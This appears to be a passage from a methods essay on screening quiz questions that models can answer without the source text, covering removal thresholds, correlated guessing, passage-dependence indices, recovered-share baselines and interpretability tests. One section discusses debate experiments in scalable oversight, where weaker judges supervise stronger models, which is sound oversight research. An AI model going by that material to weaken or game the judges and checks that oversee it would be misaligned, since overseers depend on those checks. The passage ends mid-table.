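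The evaluator should run the check on the final wording. For XL-DocBench, a model judged from summaries whether each draft question needed every selected chapter or section, but the pipeline then rewrote the questions. Experts later marked the evidence for the 1,519 final questions and found that 416 needed only one page.

### Removing questions or whole articles

RECON, SagaScale and NeoQA all remove individual questions. An evaluator can instead remove the whole article if a model answers enough of its questions, on the theory that a model which knows several details has probably learned the article.

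In this example, the article is a published report about a bridge repair. Three screening models, A, B and C, try each question once without the report. The question rule removes a question if at least two models answer it correctly. The article rule removes the report if the question rule removes at least a quarter of the questions that passed the full-text check. The one-quarter cutoff is only for illustration.

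| The question asks for | Correct with the report | Models correct without it | Question rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year the bridge first opened | Yes | A, B, C | Remove |
| Reason for the ban on heavy trucks | Yes | A, B | Remove |
| Cost of the repair | Yes | A, C | Remove |
| Name of the contractor | Yes | A | Keep |
| Number of trucks diverted each day | Yes | A | Keep |
| Number of cables replaced | Yes | None | Keep |
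| Date of reopening | Yes | None | Keep |
| Name of the chief engineer | Yes | None | Keep |
| Cause of the corrosion | Yes | None | Keep |
| Length of the longest cable | No | Not asked | Already dropped |

Nine questions pass the full-text check. The question rule removes three of them and keeps six. The article rule removes all nine, because those three make up 33 percent of the questions.

The extra loss may be justified if A is the answering model. Suppose a summary of the report leaves out the contractor's name and the number of trucks. The summary supports only four of the six remaining answers, but A can still score six out of six by supplying the other two from memory. Removing every question that A answered in the no-text test would eliminate those two, but A may also have memorized details that it failed to produce in that test, and a summary could prompt it to produce them.

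The evaluator should look at which questions a model answered, not just how many. The year the bridge opened probably appears in many other places, and an engineer could guess why a damaged bridge would be closed to heavy trucks, so answering either question is weak evidence that a model has seen the report. Of the other seven questions, B answered none, C answered one and A answered three. Only A's answers give good reason to suspect that the model learned the report or detailed coverage of it. If A is one of several models in a comparison, the evaluator should drop the report for all of them so that they still take the same test.

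The number of questions lost depends on how many articles are familiar to the models. Suppose a test has 100 articles with nine usable questions each. Thirty articles give the same results as the bridge report, and the models answer none of the questions about the other 70. The question rule leaves 810 of the 900 questions, and the article rule leaves 630.

Removing articles makes little sense when the texts are invented. No model could have learned RECON's cases, but its filter still flagged an average of about eight of the about 67 questions per case file. Removing a whole case would throw away many good questions because a few were easy to guess.

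For SagaScale, by contrast, Du and colleagues removed thousands of questions that models could answer without the text but kept all 103 novels. The remaining questions are mostly about details that the screening models failed to recall from books they may know well. Removing the most familiar novels would be safer for a test of reading, but it could leave very few.

For most quizzes built on published articles, it makes sense to apply the question rule first and then drop any article for which a model got several hard-to-guess details right. If the articles are easy to replace, as recent news is, the evaluator can set a low cutoff and collect more.

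### Reporting what the screening removed

The evaluator should report the number of questions before and after each step, separating those that failed the full-text check from those that a model answered without the text. For the bridge report under the question rule, the evaluator would report ten questions written, one dropped by the full-text check, three removed by the no-text test and six kept.

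The counts should also be reported by question type, because screening can affect some types more than others. Glockner and colleagues removed 760 of 1,438 time-span questions over their two filters, but only 362 of 1,201 multi-hop questions. When they removed a multi-hop question, they also removed the deliberately unanswerable versions made from it. Similarly, if a quiz includes reworded or translated copies of a removed question, those copies should be removed too.

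Other researchers also need the prompts, the removal rule, the number of attempts, the reasoning settings and the exact versions of the screening models. Arya used fixed versions so that a company's unannounced update could not change the results. Publishing the removed questions and the models' answers lets others apply a stricter or looser rule without repeating the whole test.

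## Setting the threshold: chance, repeated trials and passage dependence

In a no-text test, a model can guess correctly on a question it doesn't know, or miss one it usually gets right. A removal rule therefore discards some good questions and keeps some bad ones. The evaluator can estimate both error rates before running the test and use them to choose the threshold.

### Questions and articles removed by luck

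A model that picks at random among four options is right 25 percent of the time. If three models guess independently, the probability that at least two are right is

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

The first term is the probability that exactly two models are right, and the second is the probability that all three are. The two-of-three rule that Arya used for RECON would therefore remove 15.6 percent of four-option questions that none of the models knew. Removing a question when at least one model is right would remove 57.8 percent of them, and requiring all three to be right would remove only 1.6 percent.

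Lucky answers are much rarer in free response. If a guess is right 2 percent of the time, the "any" rule removes about 6 percent of unknown questions and the two-of-three rule about 0.1 percent. An evaluator testing compression can therefore use the strict "any" rule for free-response questions, but with multiple choice it would remove most of the unknown questions.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-of-three rule to 3,972 four-option questions from QuALITY, a test on long texts. The rule removed 49.7 percent of them, and 28.8 percent were answered correctly by all three models, so guessing explains only a small part of the result. If the models always answered correctly when they knew the answer and guessed independently otherwise, then they knew roughly 40 percent of the questions, and lucky guesses removed another 9 percent, or about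 370 usable questions.

The same arithmetic applies to whole articles. On ten four-option questions, a guessing model gets six or more right about 2 percent of the time. An evaluator who drops every article on which the model gets six or more right will wrongly drop about four out of 200 articles that the model has never seen.

A high threshold also lets through more articles that the model already knows something about. The table compares 200 unknown articles with 200 half-known ones. For a half-known article, the model has an 80 percent chance of answering each of five questions correctly and guesses on the other five.

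| Drop the article at | Unknown articles dropped | Half-known articles dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 right | 45 | 183 |
| 5 of 10 right | 16 | 144 |
| 6 of 10 right | 4 | 84 |
| 7 of 10 right | 1 | 33 |

With a threshold of six correct answers, the evaluator loses few unknown articles but keeps more than half of the half-known ones. Writing more questions improves both figures. With 20 questions per article and a threshold of ten, the evaluator would drop about three of the 200 unknown articles and 141 of the half-known ones.

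In the bridge-repair example, the article rule dropped a report if the question rule removed at least a quarter of its questions. That cutoff would be too low for a multiple-choice quiz. With nine four-option questions and a two-of-three rule, guessing alone would remove three or more questions about 15 percent of the time, so the report would be dropped.

### Models that guess alike

These calculations assume that the models guess independently, but models tend to favor the same options. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave 13 models the answer options from a Ukrainian examination for judges, without the questions. Ten of the other 12 chose the same option as Claude Haiku 4.5 between 42 and 53 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from independent random guesses.

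Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Two models that each choose at random among a question's three wrong options would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports much higher rates, including 97 percent for two closely related Llama models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

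One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models learn similar facts and misconceptions and tend to choose similar answers. The questions may also contribute, since one wrong option may be more plausible than the others. An error in the answer key would make several models that chose the correct answer appear to share a mistake.

If three models always gave the same answer, the two-of-three rule would work like a single attempt by one model and remove 25 percent of unknown questions instead of 15.6. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for cases in between:

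*Z* = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) ξ

Here *Z* determines whether a model gets a question right, *U* is a random influence shared by all the models, and ξ is a random influence specific to each model. The correlation ρ runs from 0 for independent models to 1 for identical ones. If each model has a 25 percent chance of being right and ρ is 0.5, the two-of-three rule removes about 21 percent of unknown questions.

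Correlation also means that extra models add less information than the same number of independent models would. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in rough numerical estimates. It was 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. With a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* answers is about as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. By this formula, 30 different models provide about as much information as 1.65 independent answers, three different models about as much as 1.4, and three attempts by one model about as much as 1.07.

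Those figures come from small models and numerical estimates, so they may not apply directly to quiz answers marked right or wrong. They still suggest that an evaluator learns more by adding a different model than by running the same one again.

The benefit of choosing models from different companies is less clear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about two to seven percentage points, depending on the dataset. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between models from the same family and other models.

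### Known questions that survive

To see how many known questions a rule misses, suppose a quiz has 1,000 four-option questions and the model knows the answers to 500 of them. It has an 80 percent chance of answering each known question correctly, because a model doesn't always produce a fact it has learned, and a 25 percent chance for each unknown question.

After one attempt, the evaluator removes every question the model got right. This leaves 375 unknown questions and 100 known ones, so 21 percent of the remaining quiz is known. If the model retakes this quiz without the text, its expected score is 0.21 × 80 + 0.79 × 25, or about 37 percent.

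The table shows what other rules would leave, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Rule | Unknown questions left | Known questions left | Known share of survivors | No-text score on new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 500 | 500 | 50% | 53% |
| One attempt, remove if right | 375 | 100 | 21% | 37% |
| Three attempts, remove if any right | 211 | 4 | 2% | 26% |
| Three attempts, remove at two right | 422 | 52 | 11% | 31% |
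| Three attempts, remove if all right | 492 | 244 | 33% | 43% |
| Eight attempts, remove at five right | 486 | 28 | 5% | 28% |

Screening with one attempt keeps almost the same number of questions as the two-of-three rule, but the two-of-three rule keeps about half as many whose answers the model already knows. Using eight attempts with a threshold of five keeps more unknown questions and even fewer known ones.

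The evaluator has to measure the no-text score of the surviving questions on new attempts. The screening answers understate it, because the rule used them to decide which questions to keep. After a one-attempt screening, the model's score on the survivors is zero by construction, but its expected score on a new attempt is 37 percent. Under the two-of-three rule, the survivors average 18 percent in the screening and 31 percent afterward. This is regression to the mean, and it also happened with SagaScale, a test based on novels, where models correctly answered some of the surviving questions on a second attempt.

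Repeated attempts help only if the answers can vary. At a temperature of zero, a model given the same prompt usually repeats its answer, so three attempts may give no more information than one. Ovcharov shuffled the answer options for each of Haiku's eight attempts and removed an item if Haiku was right at least five times. A model that guessed independently each time would get at least five right 2.7 percent of the time. Some orders repeated by chance, so each item appeared in an average of 6.9 different orders.

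Even with shuffling, the results were far from independent guesses. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 of the 11,990 items, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. It was never right on 29.3 percent, compared with an expected 10 percent. On many items, Haiku therefore consistently favored the same option, whether or not it was correct. Removing an item is right when the model consistently favors the correct option, because it can answer without the missing material. The 25 percent chance of a right answer is an average over many unknown questions, so the table can't predict the exact result for a real quiz.

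Because a model's answer preferences persist, it can score below chance on the surviving questions even on a new attempt. Haiku scored 20.4 percent on the items that its own screening kept. GPT-5.6, which took no part in the screening, scored 51.5 percent on the same items with the questions hidden. Eltahir and colleagues found a lower score on QuALITY, where Qwen3-8B, also not used for screening, scored 33 percent without the texts. If Qwen3-8B correctly answered 80 percent of the questions covered by its prior knowledge and 25 percent of the rest by guessing, its prior knowledge covered about 15 percent of the surviving questions. The evaluator should therefore rerun the no-text test on each model that will take the final quiz.

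### Passage dependence in tests for people

Educational researchers have studied the same problem since the 1930s. They use the term passage dependence for how much a correct answer depends on having read the source text. Liang describes a 1964 experiment by Preston, who gave 128 college freshmen 30 reading questions without the passages. Each question had five options, so guessing would get six right on average. The students averaged 8.34, about what they would get if they knew three of the answers and guessed the rest.

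That gain is too small to distinguish from luck when one student answers 30 questions. But if 128 students guessed independently, luck would rarely move their average score by more than about 0.4 of a question. Testing many people also makes it possible to measure individual questions, which is much harder with three language models that share preferences.

In 1972, Pyrczak introduced an index for a single question:

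*I* = *Pe* − *Pm*

*Pe* is the share of people who should answer correctly by chance, and *Pm* is the share who actually answer correctly without the passage. An index of zero means people without the passage do no better than guessing, and a negative index means the question is partly answerable without it.

Tuinman objected that this index ignores how people do when they have the passage. He proposed the passage dependence index, or PDI:

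PDI = 1 − (share correct without the passage ÷ share correct with it)

A higher PDI means greater passage dependence. Suppose 40 percent of people answer a four-option question correctly without the passage, and 80 percent do so with the passage. Pyrczak's index is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15, and Tuinman's is 1 − 0.40/0.80 = 0.50.

The two indices disagree when a question is hard even with the passage. If 25 percent answer correctly without it and only 30 percent with it, Pyrczak's index rises to 0, while Tuinman's PDI falls to 0.17. This second question is better by Pyrczak's index because nobody can guess it reliably, but worse by the PDI because the passage hardly helps. The passage may not contain the answer, the answer key may be wrong, or the question may be too difficult.

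This problem occurs in real tests. In 1977, Scherich and Hanna used the PDI to find flawed questions in the Nelson Reading Skills Test, which they gave to about 1,600 pupils in grades 4 and 6. Some questions were hard, and pupils did no better on them with the passages than without them.

The PDI also depends on how well the reader does with the passage. If two people each have a 25 percent chance of guessing an answer without the passage, but with it one is right 95 percent of the time and the other only 50 percent, the question has a PDI of 0.74 for the first and 0.50 for the second. On a four-option question with no other clues, the expected PDI can't exceed 0.75, because a quarter of guesses are right.

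The choice may matter little in practice. Hastings (1983), in *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items*, ranked 60 questions from a fifth-grade test by four indices, including these two. The rankings were very similar, so Hastings used the simplest index, Pyrczak's, for most of the analysis. An evaluator who has already dropped questions that fail the full-text check can also use Pyrczak's index, since that check removes most of the cases where the two indices disagree.

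Both indices are unreliable if the evaluator has only a few answers. After a single attempt, the share correct is always 0 or 100 percent. Even with eight independent attempts on a question that a model can only guess, the share typically differs from 25 percent by about 15 percentage points, so an index of −0.15 could easily be luck.

Tuinman's own study, published in 1973–74, was the largest of its kind. He gave five major standardized reading tests to 9,451 pupils in grades 4 to 6. Guessing would have given them 25 percent correct, but their average scores without the passages ranged from 32 to 50 percent. Liang notes that fourth graders did best on the questions that pupils could answer without the passages. This is surprising because they had the least background knowledge, and the study doesn't explain it.

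Some questions can also be very easy to answer without the passage even when the average score is near chance. Cheng and Gao (2002), in *Passage Dependence in Standardized Reading Comprehension*, tested two groups of Chinese university students on the College English Test without the passages. The groups averaged 39.91 and 28.89 percent, but on some questions as many as 94 and 88 percent of students answered correctly. An evaluator who looked only at the second group's average might have kept the whole test.

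Keenan and Betjemann found in 2006 that undergraduates who had not seen the passages could answer 86 percent of the questions in the Gray Oral Reading Test at rates above chance. They also found that children with reading disabilities did as well as children without them on questions that people could answer without the passage, but worse on the others. A test with too many questions that do not require the passage can therefore fail to identify children who need help.

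The fifth edition of the test replaced all of these questions. PAR, a distributor of the test, describes the new questions as passage-dependent and attributes this to their open-ended format. But Charland and colleagues showed that an open-ended format doesn't guarantee passage dependence.

### Passage dependence in tests for machines

The same flaw appeared in reading tests for machines. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran reading systems on five well-known tests after removing the useful information from the passages. Where a system had to choose an answer from the passage, they scattered the possible answers through random text so that it could still choose one.

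The table shows some of their results as percentages, along with the PDI calculated from them. In the Children's Book Test, a system fills in a word missing from a story, and in Who-did-What it fills in a name missing from a news report. bAbI consists of 20 artificial tasks. The SQuAD scores include partial credit for overlapping words, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Test | With the passage | Without it | PDI |
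|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 0.95 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 0.67 |
| Who-did-What, strict version | 67.0 | 41.8 | 0.38 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 0.32 |
| bAbI, task 18 | 93 | 91 | 0.02 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | −0.06 |

The negative PDI means the system did slightly better without the story. A sentence's grammar and wording often suggest which verb is missing, so a system can fill it in without knowing what came before. The CNN test had a much higher PDI, probably because its designers had replaced the names in the articles with neutral markers.

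Kaushik and Lipton also hid the questions instead of the passages. On 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, a system that saw only the passage was right more than half the time. On the Children's Book Test, one system filled in missing names about as well with only the last sentence of the story as with all 20. These results are another reason to test partial texts as well as no text.

The 4 percent score on SQuAD without the passage came from a 2018 system that had learned mainly from SQuAD itself. Current language models know far more about the Wikipedia subjects that SQuAD covers, so SQuAD's PDI may be much lower for them. Because the PDI depends on the system as well as the test, an evaluator can't assume that an old result applies to a new model.

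Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, trained one system with passages and another without them. On RACE++, a set of English reading questions for Chinese students, the system without passages scored 59.1 percent, compared with 86.8 percent for the one with passages and 25 percent for guessing. The researchers suggest that test writers use such systems to check new questions.

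Two of their other results show how the choice of index can change a conclusion. DREAM contains three-option questions about dialogues, and the task in IBM-Debater is to decide whether a speech argues for or against a position.

| Test | Chance | Without the text | With it | Pyrczak's *I* | PDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 33.3% | 46.1% | 86.0% | −0.13 | 0.46 |
| IBM-Debater | 50.0% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 0 | 0.23 |

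Systems can't beat chance on IBM-Debater without the speech, because the test has equal numbers of speeches for and against each position, but they can partly guess the answers to DREAM without its texts. DREAM still depends more on its texts by the PDI, because IBM-Debater's PDI is low: the system did poorly even with the speeches.

IBM-Debater has another weakness that neither index detects. The system scored 64.5 percent with only the first fifth of each speech and 65 percent with the full text. Speakers usually make their position clear at the start, so the test is a poor measure of whether a system followed the rest. Raina and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the share of the text supplied, which would reveal this weakness.

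A more recent paper, *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests*, proposes checking reading tests written for people by having language models answer the questions without the passages. It tries this on 79 questions about 12 passages from PIRLS, an international reading study. The standard method has one group of people answer with the passages and another without them, which requires a large field trial, whereas a model can take the test whenever a writer revises a question.

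One run wouldn't be enough to judge individual questions. If all 79 questions had four options, a model guessing at random would get about 20 right, and the writer couldn't tell which of those were flawed. A model may also know more than the fourth graders who take PIRLS, or may have seen published passages in training. Test writers should treat a right answer as a reason to review the question, and try it on children before concluding that children could guess it too.

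## Reporting the no-text score as a baseline instead of removing questions

An evaluator can keep the whole quiz, including the questions that a model can answer without the source text. The evaluator then judges each score on the text under test, such as a summary, by where it falls between the no-text score (the floor) and the full-text score (the ceiling).

### The recovered share

The recovered share expresses that position as a percentage:

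recovered share = (score − no-text score) ÷ (full-text score − no-text score)

A summary recovers 0 percent if it helps no more than a blank page, and 100 percent if it helps as much as the source text. Suppose two models take a 100-question quiz with the same summary.

| Model | No text | Summary | Full text | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 75% |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 60% |

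Model B has the higher score with the summary, but it could already answer 70 questions without any text. The full text adds 60 correct answers for A, and the summary adds 45. For B, the gains are 25 and 15. A therefore ranks first by recovered share.

This doesn't prove that A is the better reader. B already knew the familiar facts, so the 25 answers it gained from the full text may be mostly obscure details, which a summary is more likely to leave out. To check, the evaluator can compare the models on only the questions that both missed without the text. If both get about the same number of those right with the summary, the difference in recovered share probably comes from the questions rather than the models' reading.

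When one model is tested on several summaries, the floor and ceiling stay the same, so the recovered share ranks the summaries in the same order as the raw scores. It only changes how large the differences look. For model B, raw scores of 0.75 and 0.85 correspond to recovered shares of 20 and 60 percent.

The formula also accounts for lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest, so it gets about 40 right without the text. A summary supplies half of the 80 missing answers. The model now gets 20 right from prior knowledge, 40 from the summary and about 10 by guessing, for a total of about 70. If it gets all 100 right with the full text, the recovered share is 30/60, or 50 percent, which matches the share of missing answers that the summary supplied.

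### When the formula breaks down

That calculation assumes that a model whose summary lacks an answer will respond as it did with no text. An instruction to use only the supplied text breaks this assumption, because a model that obeys will withhold answers it knows, and its score may fall below the no-text floor. This method works better if the model can use whatever it knows in all three runs, since the subtraction then removes the effect of that knowledge.

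The recovered share is also unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly without the text and 95 with it, one more correct answer with the summary raises the recovered share by 20 percentage points. In such cases, the evaluator should report the three scores without the ratio or find a source text that the model knows less about.

If model B's summary contains mistakes and the model's score drops from 0.70 to 0.65, the recovered share is −20 percent. This negative share is useful because it shows that the summary did more harm than good. But an average can hide mistakes that the summary caused. B's 15 extra correct answers could be 20 that it gained minus five that it knew but got wrong after reading the summary, so the evaluator should keep the results for each question.

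If the full text lowers the score, the formula gives worse summaries higher values. GPT-4o's recall on TriviaQA was 93.0 percent without the documents and 86.8 percent with them. A summary that gave a recall of 90 percent would recover 48 percent of the difference, and a worse one that gave 86.8 percent would recover 100 percent.

The share can also exceed 100 percent, because a model may find an answer more easily in a short summary than in a long document. The full-text score depends on how well the model reads the document as well as on what the document contains, so a share above 100 percent doesn't mean that the summary contains more information than the source.

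### Estimating how much new information a collection contains

Sometimes the evaluator wants to measure the gap between floor and ceiling. *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (Karch, Engel and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this gap to decide which text collections are worth digitizing or adding to a model's training data. If a model answers questions about a collection almost as well without the texts as with them, the model would probably learn little from the collection. Screening out the questions it can answer without the texts would remove the evidence that it already knows the material.

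The researchers compared 177 doctoral theses from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, with Wikipedia articles on related subjects and with chapters that a language model wrote from the thesis titles. They divided the texts into chunks of 2,000 words and had a model write four-option questions about each chunk. They asked each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. The table gives the results for Llama 3 70B, with the gap in percentage points.

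| Collection | Without the text | With the text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPFL theses | 73.4% | 98.0% | 24.6 |
| Wikipedia articles | 83.6% | 97.8% | 14.2 |
| Model-written chapters | 85.5% | 98.8% | 13.3 |

Karch and colleagues also report a measure called information potential, which is 0.229 for the theses, 0.136 for Wikipedia and 0.125 for the model-written chapters. Their printed formula doesn't give these values when applied to the percentages above, so the plain gaps are easier to interpret. The collections rank in the same order on both measures.

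The model-written chapters are a useful control because they should contain almost nothing new to a language model. Their text still raised the score by 13.3 points. One possible reason is that the model made up some of the facts and numbers that the prompt for the chapters asked for. A gap of that size therefore isn't good evidence of new information. The gap is only about one point larger for the Wikipedia articles and about 11 points larger for the theses.

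The gap also depends on the quiz. When the researchers kept only the half of the thesis questions whose wrong options were closest in meaning to the right answer, accuracy without the text fell by about ten points, while accuracy with the text stayed steady. This widened the gap even though the theses were the same. Gaps are therefore comparable only if the evaluator writes and filters the questions the same way for every collection.

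### A quiz with a ceiling but no floor

*SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses quizzes to judge academic surveys (reviews of the research on a subject) written by AI systems. Some questions come from the technical sections of surveys by human experts. For each question, a program finds relevant passages in the AI-written survey, and a model answers from those passages. Another model grades the answer from 0 to 10 against a reference answer, with the human survey counting as 10.

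The scores were low, at 3.19 for LLM×MapReduce-V2, 1.97 for OpenAI's Deep Research, 1.58 for AutoSurvey and 1.48 for SurveyForge. The results don't include a score for the answering model with no survey, which matters because the 20 topics include well-known ones such as vision transformers and hallucination in language models.

Sun and colleagues try to reduce the no-text score to zero instead of measuring it. They instruct the answering model to use only the retrieved passages and to give a set reply if the passages aren't sufficient. The model must also cite its evidence, and an answer scores zero if the grader finds the evidence insufficient. This is stronger than the instruction alone, because a correct answer from memory gets no credit without a supporting passage. But the grader is also a language model that has prior knowledge of the subject, so it may accept a vague passage as support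 for a correct answer.

Prior knowledge can't have added much to scores this low, but even a small no-text score would affect the comparison. If the answering model scored zero without a survey, LLM×MapReduce-V2 would recover 32 percent and SurveyForge 15 percent, so LLM×MapReduce-V2 would do about twice as well. If the model scored 1.2 without a survey, the shares would be 23 and 3 percent, and LLM×MapReduce-V2 would do about seven times as well.

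The ceiling has a weakness too, because the researchers assigned the human surveys a 10 without testing them. The program could fail to find the right passage in a long human survey, just as it could in an AI-written one. Running the quiz on the human surveys would measure the ceiling, and running it with no survey to get the baseline would take even less work.

### Debates about a hidden story

Floors and ceilings also matter in research on scalable oversight, the study of how people or weaker models can supervise models that know more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. To test debate, researchers often create a difference in knowledge by letting the debaters read a story that the judge can't see. Many of these experiments use QuALITY, the reading test on long texts.

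The judge's accuracy with no story and no debate is the floor, and accuracy with the full story is the ceiling. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the earliest of these experiments, had no such floor. Its human judges could look at the story for 90 seconds. Some saw nothing else, some also saw selected quotations, and some saw quotations and an argument for each answer. Judges did best with the quotations and no arguments, and worst with only the story.

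In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counterarguments and gave the judges more time. Judges who saw the story and quotations answered 74.8 percent of questions correctly. Those who also saw arguments got 72.8 percent, or 72.2 percent after the counterarguments. The quotations-only score is a suitable baseline for testing whether arguments add anything to quotations, but it doesn't show how many questions the judges could have guessed without any of the material.

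In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges, except for short passages that the debaters chose to quote. The judges and debaters in the main experiment were human. Before each debate, the judge estimated the probability that each of two answers was right. In 91 percent of debates the estimates were between 45 and 55 percent, so the judges had almost no opinion at the start. Their accuracy was 84 percent after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer that is right half of the time.

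Those initial estimates show how confident the judges were, which may differ from how well they would have guessed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) measured the baseline directly in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by asking judges to answer with no story and no arguments. People got 60 percent right and a language model got 48 percent, while random guessing between two answers should give 50.

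The table compares the two studies, the first with human debaters and the second with language models as debaters. The recovered shares in the first two rows are calculated from the published scores, with an assumed floor of 50 percent for the first row.

| Study and judges | No story | Consultancy | Debate | Full story | Share recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimated) | 80% |
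| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% | 70–97% |
| Khan and colleagues, language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | About 60% |

If the judges in the first study could have guessed 60 percent of the answers correctly, debate would have recovered 74 percent of the gap instead of 80. The ceiling makes even more difference in the second row. Khan and colleagues didn't test people with the full stories, so they used the 89 percent reported by QuALITY's developers, though they expected the true figure to be higher for the questions they selected. Debate recovers 97 percent of the gap with a ceiling of 89 percent, but only 70 percent if people could get every question right with the story.

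Khan and colleagues call the recovered share "performance gap recovered" and also use the no-story score to check whether the model judge knew the stories from its training. The score of 48 percent is reassuring, but the main comparison used only 47 questions, and chance typically moves a score on such a short quiz by about seven points. A judge that knew a tenth of the answers would score 55 percent on average, so it could easily have scored 48.

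The concern is reasonable because the stories are old, public-domain science fiction, available free from Project Gutenberg. Michael and colleagues warn that the stories are probably in the training data of models such as GPT-4. This is harmless for the debaters, who have the full story anyway. But a judge that remembers the story can ignore the arguments and choose the right answer from memory, so its accuracy is weak evidence of whether debate helps a judge who doesn't know the truth. Memory would also raise the scores for both debate and consultancy, making them look more alike than they are.

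Subtracting the no-story score may not solve this problem, because the debaters' quotations, like a summary, can prompt memories that the question alone did not. The no-story score would then be close to chance, and the formula would count answers that came from memory as gains from the debate. An evaluator can check for this by giving the judge quotations from the story that are unrelated to the question. If accuracy rises, the quotations are probably helping the judge remember the story.

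Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used both baselines on three tasks with hidden texts: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA in which the hidden text is an expert's explanation of the answer. They tested four models as judges. On average across these tasks, debate beat the no-text baseline for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, and every judge did best with the full text. Kenton and colleagues note that models probably already know many of the facts in BoolQ. An average over the three tasks may therefore combine a high no-text score with a much lower one, so it would be safer to calculate the recovered share for each task separately.

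They also tried tasks such as mathematics and general knowledge, where no text was hidden from the judge. Debate helped little or not at all on these tasks. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, it scored lower after a debate than its baseline score from answering the question directly.

Later work still hides the story from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lets the judge read only the quotations that debaters select. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also uses QuALITY and similarly shows the judge only the debate transcript.

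*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses several baselines. In the lowest, the judge sees only the problem. In the next, it also sees another model's answer. The third adds a critic's opening response, and the full debate adds the later speeches. The researchers compare each condition with the one before it to tell whether an improvement came from the answer, the first criticism or the rest of the debate.

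A single baseline for a whole test can also be misleading. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges' accuracy was 72 percent on one story and 29 percent on another. Suppose judges who saw no debate would have scored 60 percent on the first story and 20 percent on the second. The debates would then have added 12 points and 9 points, a difference of only 3 points, compared with 43 between the final scores.

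### Descriptions of a model's internal states

Researchers in interpretability, who study how models work internally, need a similar baseline. When a language model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text at each stage. Some methods feed these activations into a second model and ask it to describe them in words. Researchers hope the descriptions will reveal what the first model knows or is doing, but the second model may instead answer from its own knowledge.

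*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these methods, Patchscopes and LIT, on questions such as which currency a country uses. In the baseline, the describing model received the original input text and the question, but no activations. If the activations added anything, the methods should have beaten this baseline. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question.

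| Model | Text only, no activations | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral | 68% | 61% | 27% |

Neither method beat the baseline on average. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then had a model answer from the reconstruction. This roughly matched LIT on most tasks. LIT's scores could therefore come from recovering the input and answering from general knowledge, without access to what the first model knew.

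To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and their attributes, such as a favorite food, and trained only the first model on their biographies. They confirmed that it had learned the facts, much as an evaluator confirms that a source text contains the answers. Both methods and the text-only baseline scored zero on all six attributes.

In a reversed experiment, only the describing model had learned about the invented people. A faithful description of the first model's activations should then have scored zero, but accuracy ranged from 12 to 50 percent, depending on the method and the attribute. None of the correct answers could have come from the first model's knowledge, though some may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes got credit if any of its many outputs was right.

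The experiments used small models with about eight billion parameters, so they don't show that every such method fails. Li and colleagues suggest a better test that uses questions the two models answer differently. If the describing model switches to the first model's answer when it receives the activations, that is evidence that it is using them.

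## Why failing without the text does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge

Screening and the recovered share both use the no-text test to find out what a model knows. A right answer is good evidence that the model doesn't need the text, but a wrong answer shows only that the model didn't produce the fact in response to that prompt. The model may still have stored the fact, and a summary of the source text may be enough for the model to recall it.

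### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two things, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where it played its first gig. A model wrote ten questions about each fact.

| Kind of question | Number per fact | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
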